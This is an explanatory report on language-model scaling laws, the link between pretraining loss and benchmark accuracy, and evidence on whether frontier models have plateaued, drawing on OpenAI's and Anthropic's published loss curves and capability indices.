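Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. They found that loss fell as a power of model size, training data or compute, as long as neither of the other two limited performance. Doubling the parameters reduced the loss by about 5%. Their formula had no term for irreducible loss, although they noted that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

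"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also concluded that developers should use extra compute mainly to make models larger. With ten times the compute, the model would be about 5.5 times larger but trained on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers largely did this. Several of the largest models of the next two years ranged from 175 to 530 billion parameters, but each was trained on about 300 billion tokens.

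Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and reached a different conclusion. They fitted the formula that most researchers now use:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" models loss as E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from its limited training data. The paper reports that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion as compute increases. It tests this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used about the same compute as Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, but scored more than seven points higher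 on MMLU.

The constants originally published for the Chinchilla scaling law were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the colours of the dots in a published chart and refitted the formula. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as one of the lead researchers later confirmed. The new constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. They imply that the best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used for Chinchilla, while the original constants implied about 70. The estimate of the irreducible loss, E, rose from 1.69 to 1.82, which again shows how hard it is to estimate.

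### Gains that shrink while the law holds

The reducible loss is the total loss minus the irreducible loss. If it fell as compute to the power −0.3, each tenfold increase in compute would halve it, because 10^−0.3 is about 0.50. Starting from a reducible loss of 0.8, three tenfold increases would lower it by 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1.

The corrected constants imply slower progress. If a developer always splits compute optimally between model size and training text, the reducible loss falls as a power of compute with exponent αβ/(α + β), or about 0.18. A tenfold increase in compute then removes about a third of the reducible loss.

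The next table applies the corrected formula to the model sizes in the invented family for two cases. In the first, the developer trains every model on 20 tokens per parameter, so a tenfold increase in size takes a hundred times the compute. In the second, the developer trains every model on the same 200 billion tokens.

| Parameters | Loss, 20 tokens per parameter | Gain | Loss, 200 billion tokens | Gain |
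|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 2.131 | | 2.131 | |
| 100 billion | 1.955 | 0.176 | 2.042 | 0.088 |
| 1,000 billion | 1.878 | 0.077 | 2.003 | 0.040 |
| 10,000 billion | 1.844 | 0.034 | 1.985 | 0.018 |
| Unlimited | 1.817 | 0.027 | 1.970 | 0.015 |

These numbers illustrate the shape of the law and are not a forecast, because the largest model in the original experiments had about 16 billion parameters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, advises treating such laws as local descriptions of the data, since their slopes vary between training setups.

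### The plateau that the law predicts

When the amount of text is fixed, the data term B/D^β stays the same however large the model becomes. With 200 billion tokens it is 0.153, so the loss can never fall below 1.970. Beyond 1,000 billion parameters, making the model larger can lower the loss by at most 0.032. If the smallest reduction that mattered were 0.05, the loss would have reached a real plateau, and that plateau would confirm the law. Kaplan and colleagues' formula also sets a floor on the loss when data is fixed, and they warned of diminishing returns when either size or data stays fixed.

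The large models of 2020 to 2022 were close to this situation. By the corrected formula, Gopher's reducible loss was 0.182, of which 0.132 came from the data term. Doubling Gopher's size would have lowered its loss by about 0.011, and doubling its training text by about 0.030. Chinchilla also outperformed Megatron-Turing NLG, which had 530 billion parameters and 270 billion training tokens. The larger models were trained on too little text, but anyone who plotted the scores of these models against their parameter counts could have concluded that size had stopped helping.

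Plateaus like this can still appear when a developer trains every model size on the same large corpus. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. Developers often train small models on far more text than that because small models are cheaper to run. A corpus that is ample for the small models may be too small for the largest, so the gains at the top of the range shrink faster than they would if the corpus grew with model size.

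### From loss to a right answer

On many multiple-choice benchmarks, the model does not write an answer. Researchers calculate the score from the probabilities that it gives to the choices. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed this calculation step by step:

1. Take the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the text of the right choice. This is the same kind of quantity as pretraining loss, but for one short text instead of an average over a large corpus.
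2. Convert the logarithm back into a probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of all the choices on offer, which gives the right choice's share.
4. Score the question 1 if the right choice has the largest share and 0 otherwise.

For each question, they measured how strongly the result of each step correlated with training compute across the models of a family. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, about 90% had a correlation above 0.75 at step 1. Step 2 preserves the order of the models, so it leaves rank correlations unchanged. At step 3, only about 40% still had a correlation above 0.75, and step 4 lowered the correlations further. Other benchmarks showed the same pattern.

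Steps 3 and 4 weaken the link because they bring in the wrong choices. Here is an invented question with four choices:

| Model | Right choice | Most tempting wrong choice | Other two choices together | Right choice's share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 38% | 1 |
| Medium | 4% | 6% | 2% | 33% | 0 |
| Large | 16% | 12% | 2% | 53% | 1 |

The probability of the right choice quadruples at each step, so its logarithm rises by equal amounts, while the score goes from 1 to 0 and back to 1. The medium model has learned that both the right choice and the tempting wrong one are plausible, but the wrong one's probability has risen more. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong choices tend to rise together with compute. However, among questions where the right choice had the same probability, the probabilities of the wrong ones varied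 by many orders of magnitude.

They argue that these fluctuations do not cancel when averaged over questions. A shift of probability between two wrong choices changes the score only if one of them was close in probability to the right one. However, their correlations are for single questions. A benchmark score averages hundreds or thousands of questions, so its trend may be much smoother than the trend for any one of them. Their models also had no more than about 13 billion parameters, and the study does not cover reasoning models that write out their work before answering, for which loss affects the score differently.

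### Metrics that create or hide jumps

The scoring rule can also change the shape of the trend. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, arithmetic scores jumped between the models with 13 and 175 billion parameters. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and argued that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models.

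In 2023, Schaeffer and others replied that many of these jumps were a mirage produced by the choice of metric. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, restate the simplest version of the argument. If a model has to produce an answer of ℓ tokens exactly, then roughly

accuracy = exp(−ℓ × loss per token)

The table shows what happens when the loss on the answer halves at each step.

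| Loss per token | One-token answers | Five-token answers | Twenty-token answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.000 | 37% | 1% | 0% |
| 0.500 | 61% | 8% | 0% |
| 0.250 | 78% | 29% | 1% |
| 0.125 | 88% | 54% | 8% |
| 0.0625 | 94% | 73% | 29% |

The loss improves by the same amount in all three columns. A researcher who tests one-token answers sees gains shrink from 24 points to 6 and might report a plateau. With twenty-token answers, the score stays near zero for two steps and then climbs 20 points in the last, which looks like a sudden new ability.

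The choice of metric does not explain every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues replaced accuracy on MMLU and C-Eval, another benchmark, with two continuous measures, the probability of the right choice and the Brier score (the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the right answer). Like accuracy, both began to improve only once pretraining loss had fallen below a threshold. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists other tasks where jumps remain after the metric is changed, including modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic symbols. In their 2024 study, Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the Brier score was hardly more predictable than the right choice's share of the probability, because both depend on the wrong choices.

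Someone investigating a plateau can report the log probability of the correct answers alongside accuracy. If log probability keeps rising with model size while accuracy stays flat, the larger models are still improving on the questions in a way that accuracy doesn't measure.

### Laws that predict scores

Gadre and colleagues tried to predict error rates from loss. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three bodies of text and fitted

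error = ε − k × exp(−γ × loss)

where ε, k and γ are constants. They then predicted the results of a model with 6.9 billion parameters from smaller models that had used at most a twentieth of its compute. For the average error over 17 tasks, the prediction was off by 0.05%, 0.14% and 2.94% of the true value, depending on the training text. For single tasks the misses were much larger. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage, they ranged from 26% to 82%.

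The accurate predictions of the average also depended on including one large model, with 1.4 billion parameters, in the fit. Without it, the smallest prediction error grew from 0.05% to 10.64%.

In data from the same experiments, Lourie, Hu and Cho found that only 18 of 46 tasks (39%) improved predictably as loss fell. Both findings can be true, because an average can be smooth even when most of the tasks in it are not. Gadre and colleagues also averaged over only 17 of the 46 tasks, the ones on which at least one of their 154-million-parameter models scored at least ten points above chance.

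Lourie, Hu and Cho add that the trend depends on the text used to measure loss. Models trained on C4 and models trained on RedPajama, both web collections, followed the same curve on HellaSwag when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured it on computer code, the models trained on C4 seemed much better for the same loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which collection looked better. The number of answer choices may matter too. Commonsense QA scores rose and then fell in one group's experiments but followed a clean scaling law in another's, and the experiments differed partly in how many choices each question offered.

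A team at Apple left loss out altogether. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted accuracy directly to training compute C:

−ln(accuracy) = A / C^α

One study ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and used 12 benchmarks to test a scaling law that predicts accuracy directly, without first predicting loss. For multiple-choice tests, the researchers rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores zero. In the main test, they kept the ratio at 20 tokens per parameter, fitted the law to the smaller runs and predicted runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2.0 points, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K. In a separate comparison, the direct law had an average error of 1.5 points, while two methods that predict loss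 and then convert it to accuracy had average errors of 4.4 and 4.7. The researchers attribute the difference to errors in the predicted loss, which grow when a second formula converts loss to accuracy.

Under the Apple law, accuracy follows an S-shaped curve, in which the gain from each tenfold increase in compute is largest when accuracy is about 37% and shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%. If the training text grew in proportion to model size and the questions are not multiple choice, the law and the scores of the invented family's small and medium models imply 83.4% for the large one. The large model scored 81.6%, which is 1.8 points lower, but the paired standard error of that difference is about 2.4 points. The family's slowdown is therefore compatible with a law in which accuracy keeps rising toward 100%.

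A second version of the law, like the loss formula, has separate terms for model size and the amount of training text. If the amount of text is fixed, accuracy levels off below 100% as models grow, so the data-limited plateau also appears in benchmark scores.

Krajewski and colleagues list conditions under which their law applies. Each benchmark has a minimum compute below which predictions are unreliable, and they left out runs that scored less than five points above chance. The training text must also stay the same. Models trained only on C4 did no better than chance on code and mathematics. They did not test post-training or give calibrated intervals for their predictions. These conditions probably explain much of the contrast with the 39% from Lourie, Hu and Cho, because that study included many tasks on which small models had barely begun to improve.

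### When the training text stays the same

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, studied how loss on general text relates to loss on the right answers to benchmark questions. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints and found that a power law links the two:

loss on right answers = K × (loss on general text − E₁)^κ + E₂

E₁ and E₂ are the irreducible losses on the two kinds of text, and K and κ are constants. This curve changed a lot with the training text. Model size and context length made almost no difference to it, and replacing the transformer with Mamba, which processes text very differently, changed it only slightly.

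They illustrate this with models of about 420 million parameters, each trained on about 8 billion tokens:

| Training text | Design | Average loss on general text | Average loss on right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | Llama (a transformer) | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| C4 (general web pages) | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |

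All four models had nearly the same loss on general text, but those trained on educational pages did much better on the benchmark questions. Comparing pretraining losses is therefore a poor way to judge the ability of models trained on different text.

For models trained on the same text, Lourie, Cho and colleagues treat pretraining loss as a stand-in for capability. They compared two ways to arrange normalization layers and found that, on several easy benchmarks, accuracy followed the same trend against pretraining loss under both arrangements. So a larger and a smaller model trained on the same text to the same loss should have similar abilities before post-training.

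Models with the same accuracy can have different losses. On ARC Challenge, Mayilvahanan and colleagues' Mamba models never did better than chance, yet their loss on the right answers kept falling along the predicted curve. The link between loss and ability may also not hold under new training methods. Mayilvahanan and colleagues cite a study in which researchers gradually added layers to a model during training, and loss then translated into accuracy quite differently.

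### What a flat score says about each law

If the score on one benchmark is confirmed to be flat between two model sizes, the consequences differ between scaling laws.

| Law | What it predicts | What the flat score means for it |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Pretraining loss | Nothing by itself, because the formula contains no score |
| Gadre and colleagues | Average error over many tasks | Little, because single tasks often depart from the average; a flat average while loss fell substantially would count against it |
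| Krajewski and colleagues | Accuracy on each benchmark | Evidence against it, if the score is well below the benchmark's ceiling and the training text grew with the model |
| Mayilvahanan and colleagues | Loss on the right answers | Nothing, unless the loss on the right answers is also flat while pretraining loss falls |

To test the loss law, the developer has to measure loss. As with scores, the developer can fit the law without the largest model, predict that model's loss with an interval, and then measure its loss on text that none of the models was trained on. A loss above the whole interval would be evidence against the law, and the evidence would be much stronger if the gap kept growing with model size. The number of training tokens has to grow with the number of parameters, because the law predicts a flat loss among models all trained on the same 200 billion tokens.

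This test can detect much smaller changes than a benchmark of 500 questions can. The corrected formula predicts that loss will fall by 0.077 between 100 billion and 1,000 billion parameters, with 20 tokens per parameter. Loss varied with a standard deviation of about 0.008 across repeated training runs of a model with 300 million parameters, so chance differences between runs would be unlikely to hide a fall that large. But the fit is uncertain too. Besiroglu and colleagues put the standard error of the irreducible loss alone at 0.03, so a loss 0.01 or 0.02 away from the prediction would prove little.

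## Have the largest models stopped improving with scale?

A proper test would need several very large models of different sizes, all trained by one developer with the same recipe, but leading developers rarely disclose even the sizes of their best models. The closest public evidence is the pretraining loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic released in late 2026 and indices that combine many benchmarks into one ability score. Both track successive models over time, so they can show whether models have stopped improving but not, by themselves, whether extra size has stopped helping.

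### OpenAI's loss curve

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI models on code from the company's own codebase that it keeps out of the training data. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and OpenAI has since got below 0.8. A loss of 0.91 means that GPT-4 typically gave the correct next token about a 40% chance, and a loss of 0.76 raises that to about 47%. According to Pachocki, a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

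Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted their two lines to this series with a break in February 2026, leaving out OpenAI's newest, unreleased model. METR now puts the speed-up at roughly four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Such a wide range is to be expected, because the fit has four adjustable numbers (a starting level, two slopes and the date of the break) and at most 13 models to determine them.

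The first line, with its slope of 0.022 a year, also fits its own period poorly. The loss fell by about 0.08 in the few months between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, as much as that line falls in more than three and a half years. Over the next two years it fell by less than 0.01, to 0.902 for o3. The nearly flat stretch lasted almost three years, until another large drop that Mowshowitz dates to GPT-5.3, in 2026. In late 2025, someone with these figures could reasonably have said that OpenAI's pretraining loss had levelled off, but would have been wrong to expect it to stay level.

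### Better models at the same loss

Models improved a great deal during the flat stretch. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) uses item response theory, and Anthropic has its own version, the AECI. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of an Anthropic post on loss, gives both numbers for four OpenAI models.

| Model | Release | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
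| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. The gap is smaller among Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have almost the same loss, and they score 130, 133 and 140.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, explains that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from feedback. Large-scale reinforcement learning raised capability a lot but left the loss almost unchanged. Pachocki similarly says that letting a model reason in steps before it answers does not lower its perplexity.

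To see how much progress occurs without any change in loss, Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, studied 19 reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. They came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranged from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted

ECI = a + b × loss + c × release date

and found that c was 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year. About half of their progress (52%, with an interval from 35% to 75%) would therefore have happened at constant loss, and the other half went along with lower loss.

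OpenAI's models improved much faster than this at constant loss, gaining 22 points in less than a year from GPT-4o to o3. This is probably because their gain includes the one-time switch to reasoning models, while all of Ivanov's models were already reasoning models. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result applies to closed models. The formula has no term for size, so the half of the gain that came with lower loss could be due to larger models, more text or better training methods.

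### GPT-4.5

GPT-4.5 is the closest thing to a size comparison in OpenAI's series. Its loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, which Mowshowitz attributes to its larger size, although OpenAI hasn't published that size. On the AECI, however, it scored 5.5 points below o1, released two months earlier, and 12 points below o3, released two months later. A ranking by score therefore places GPT-4.5 below models that reached their scores by means other than greater size.

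Many people already doubted that making models larger would keep improving them. Weeks before GPT-4.5's release, Caputo (2025) wrote in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that evidence was growing that pretraining "may be hitting a wall", and that the big companies were turning instead to reasoning at the time of use. This was an accurate description of OpenAI's loss since GPT-4.

For the effect of size, though, the better comparison is between GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, because neither is a reasoning model. GPT-4.5 scored ten points higher and came out nine months later. Epoch AI estimates that models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year on its index, so ten points is about 20 months of progress. This assumes that a point means the same on both indices, which seems roughly right, since o1 scores 142.5 on one and 142.7 on the other, and o3 scores 149 and 147.1. GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o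 probably also differed in training text and post-training. On this evidence, the larger model brought a real gain that reasoning models overshadowed.

OpenAI judged GPT-4.5 more by loss on its own held-out code than by public benchmarks. The software company Weights & Biases attributes this choice to contamination, because the huge amounts of internet text used for training often include benchmark questions or close variants, so a higher score may reflect memorization. Benchmarks on which models already scored near the maximum would also have hidden some of the gain.

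GPT-4.5 also shows how badly an estimated limit can fail. Suppose that a forecaster in early 2025 knew the three losses and treated GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 as equal steps in scale. The gains were 0.08 and 0.034. The formula for a power law approaching a limit, adapted to a falling quantity, gives

limit = 0.876 − 0.034² / (0.080 − 0.034) = 0.85

OpenAI went below 0.8 in 2026. The estimate may have been about right for 2025 methods, and later improvements in data and training may have moved the whole curve, but the estimate would still have produced a bad forecast.

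### Could the curve be an artefact?

Critics have raised several objections to OpenAI's figures, and they don't all apply to the same part of the curve.

One concerns the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for this. Loss is an average per token, so it depends on where the cuts fall. Suppose a passage takes 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer and a model's average loss on it is 0.91, for a total of 910. If the new tokenizer needs only 950 tokens, a model that predicts the passage equally well has an average loss of 0.96. That increase would hide progress as large as the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. The switch in tokenizers could make the flat stretch look flatter than it was, but it could not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

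OpenAI also admits that the amount of held-out text is small. If token losses were independent with a standard deviation of 2, 10,000 tokens would give a standard error of 0.02 and a million would give 0.002. Tokens in the same file are not independent, so the true error would be larger. However, every model is tested on the same text, which makes the differences between models more precise. With a small enough set, the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 could be partly noise. The fall of about 0.15 from GPT-4 to the model at 0.76 is much harder to explain as noise.

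Toby Ord's objection applies directly to the recent fall in loss. According to Ivanov, Ord is concerned that OpenAI measures loss on code while developers have been training recent models with more emphasis on code. A model trained on more code will predict code better, whether or not it has improved at anything else. Raschka reads the curve as proof that pretraining has not plateaued, but he also thinks some future gains may come from working out how much code to put in the training mix.

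Ivanov's data partly answer this. Ivanov calculated each open model's loss on web pages, code and miscellaneous text, all written after the models' training data ended, and corrected for differences between tokenizers. The three measures correlated strongly, and the choice among them hardly changed the 52% estimate, so loss on code is less likely to be a misleading guide to general ability. These results do not show how steeply OpenAI's loss would have fallen on ordinary prose. OpenAI could settle that by publishing the same curve for a second kind of text.

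The speed-up could also be real but temporary. Improvements to pretraining may have accumulated while OpenAI's progress came mostly from post-training and reasoning, and then arrived together in 2026. If so, the rate will drop again once OpenAI has used up the backlog. Pachocki, by contrast, thinks a similar burst of pretraining advances could come as early as 2027, and he expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70. At 0.156 a year, a fall from 0.76 to that range would take five or six months. If the true rate is between four and ten times the old one of 0.022, it would take between three and eleven months. If the speed-up came from a backlog, it could take much longer.

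### Why the capability indices show no break

Techkoll reports that METR found no break in early 2026 in either the ECI or its own METR Capability Index, though one might expect capability indices to speed up if pretraining sped up so much then. The METR Capability Index comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

In a note of 5 December, three METR researchers suggested an explanation. Models differ in how well the base model predicts text and in how well they turn extra output tokens into better answers. Both indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so progress in either ability raises the score. The balance between the two has changed over time in OpenAI's models. In an invented example, an index might rise by 14 points a year, with 2 points from lower loss and 12 from better use of tokens in 2025, then 8 from lower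 loss and 6 from better use of tokens in 2026. The loss curve would bend sharply while the index kept rising at the same rate.

METR describes this as a possible explanation, in a format that gets less review than its research reports. One could test it by giving every model the same low limit on output tokens. If the explanation is right, the break should appear in those scores, because a model with few tokens can gain little by using them well.

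A simpler possibility is that a bend shows up in one curve and not the other because loss and the index use different scales. This could happen even if both measured the same progress perfectly. Nobody knows how many index points a given fall in loss should bring, or whether a fall from 0.9 to 0.8 should bring as many as a fall from 0.8 to 0.7. The units of the index are also partly a matter of convention.

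The indices contradict a general plateau. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Before that, the record barely moved for long periods. Epoch AI also reports that GPT-4 held first place for about a year after its release in March 2023, while the next-longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months. Progress sped up after GPT-4's long lead, which could have passed for evidence of a plateau in early 2024.

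Differences between neighbouring models on the index are often smaller than the uncertainty in their scores. In Epoch AI's data, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 (90% interval 151.5 to 158.4), and GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 (149.0 to 157.0) a month later. At 14 points a year, an interval eight points wide covers about seven months of progress. The index can therefore show a trend over a year or two, but similar scores from two consecutive releases are almost no evidence of whether progress has stopped.

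### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December in response to Pachocki. Each company measures loss on its own code, so readers can compare the slopes but not the values. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the post, notes that the curve runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a much lower loss and a clearly higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model at the time.

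According to Techkoll, METR thinks that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though the speed-up is less clear than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. OpenAI's flat stretch therefore seems to reflect what OpenAI was doing in those years, since Anthropic's loss should have levelled off too if pretraining in general had reached its limit.

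Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but warns against using it alone as a basis for limits on AI development. Loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, and it can change with how a company trains its models or formats the test. The same caution applies when looking for a plateau, because a company could change its training or test format without making its models better or worse.

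Anthropic's capability scores have their own break in late 2025, when they began rising faster. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate of the speed-up on the AECI. METR thought AI assistance with research had probably caused much of the speed-up, but it had no decisive evidence. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations.

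The blogger nostalgebraist proposed a different cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* in late 2026. Progress on the ECI roughly doubled in speed for OpenAI's models in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. If each company sped up once, by a similar factor, Anthropic's speed-up may have come from the same switch to large-scale reinforcement learning, a year later. Progress at the frontier would then have doubled in speed once rather than twice.

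Larger models may have contributed too. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's chart with different subsets of models, including one that followed only Anthropic's largest family at each time, first Opus and then Mythos. The scores fit a jump when Mythos arrived, followed by a moderate speed-up, with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. METR rejects a jump alone as the explanation. If the jump came from Mythos's greater size, it is evidence that size still helps. However, the result depends on one person's choice of models and lines, and Mythos differs from Opus in more than size.

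### The sceptical case

Every five years, Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks a panel of experts to assess the state of the field. Its third report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, came out on 10 November 2026. According to Constantin (2026), *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, the panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years, but thinks that new, high-quality data is now running short and that the compute for the largest models costs too much. The panel expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

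These claims are mostly about supply and cost, and they are weaker than the claim that larger models no longer do better. A developer could run out of money for a tenfold increase in size while every doubling still brought the gain that a scaling law predicts. The shortage of data is closer to a real plateau, because under the loss formula, loss cannot fall below a certain level when the amount of text is fixed.

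The losses OpenAI published 12 days after the AI100 report count against any suggestion that pretraining had stopped improving. But they do not contradict the AI100 panel's view of where progress will come from. According to 机器之心, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new records, with less than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations each, often far less. He thought that people tended to overestimate the compute involved. If he is right, better methods and data, and not just greater scale, may account for much of the recent fall in loss.

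A sceptic can also argue that the strong gains since 2024 came from one new technique, reinforcement learning for reasoning, and will fade once developers have exploited it. Trends over time can't settle this, because an S-shaped curve looks much like a steady or accelerating one until it begins to bend. The second fall in OpenAI's loss weakens the argument because it points to another source of progress, though both sources could still slow down.

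The chart against training compute that Raschka asked for would help, although newer models on it would still benefit from better training recipes. Without that chart, a fall in loss could come from more parameters, more text, a different mix of text or a more efficient method, and a flat stretch could mean that a developer chose not to build larger models.
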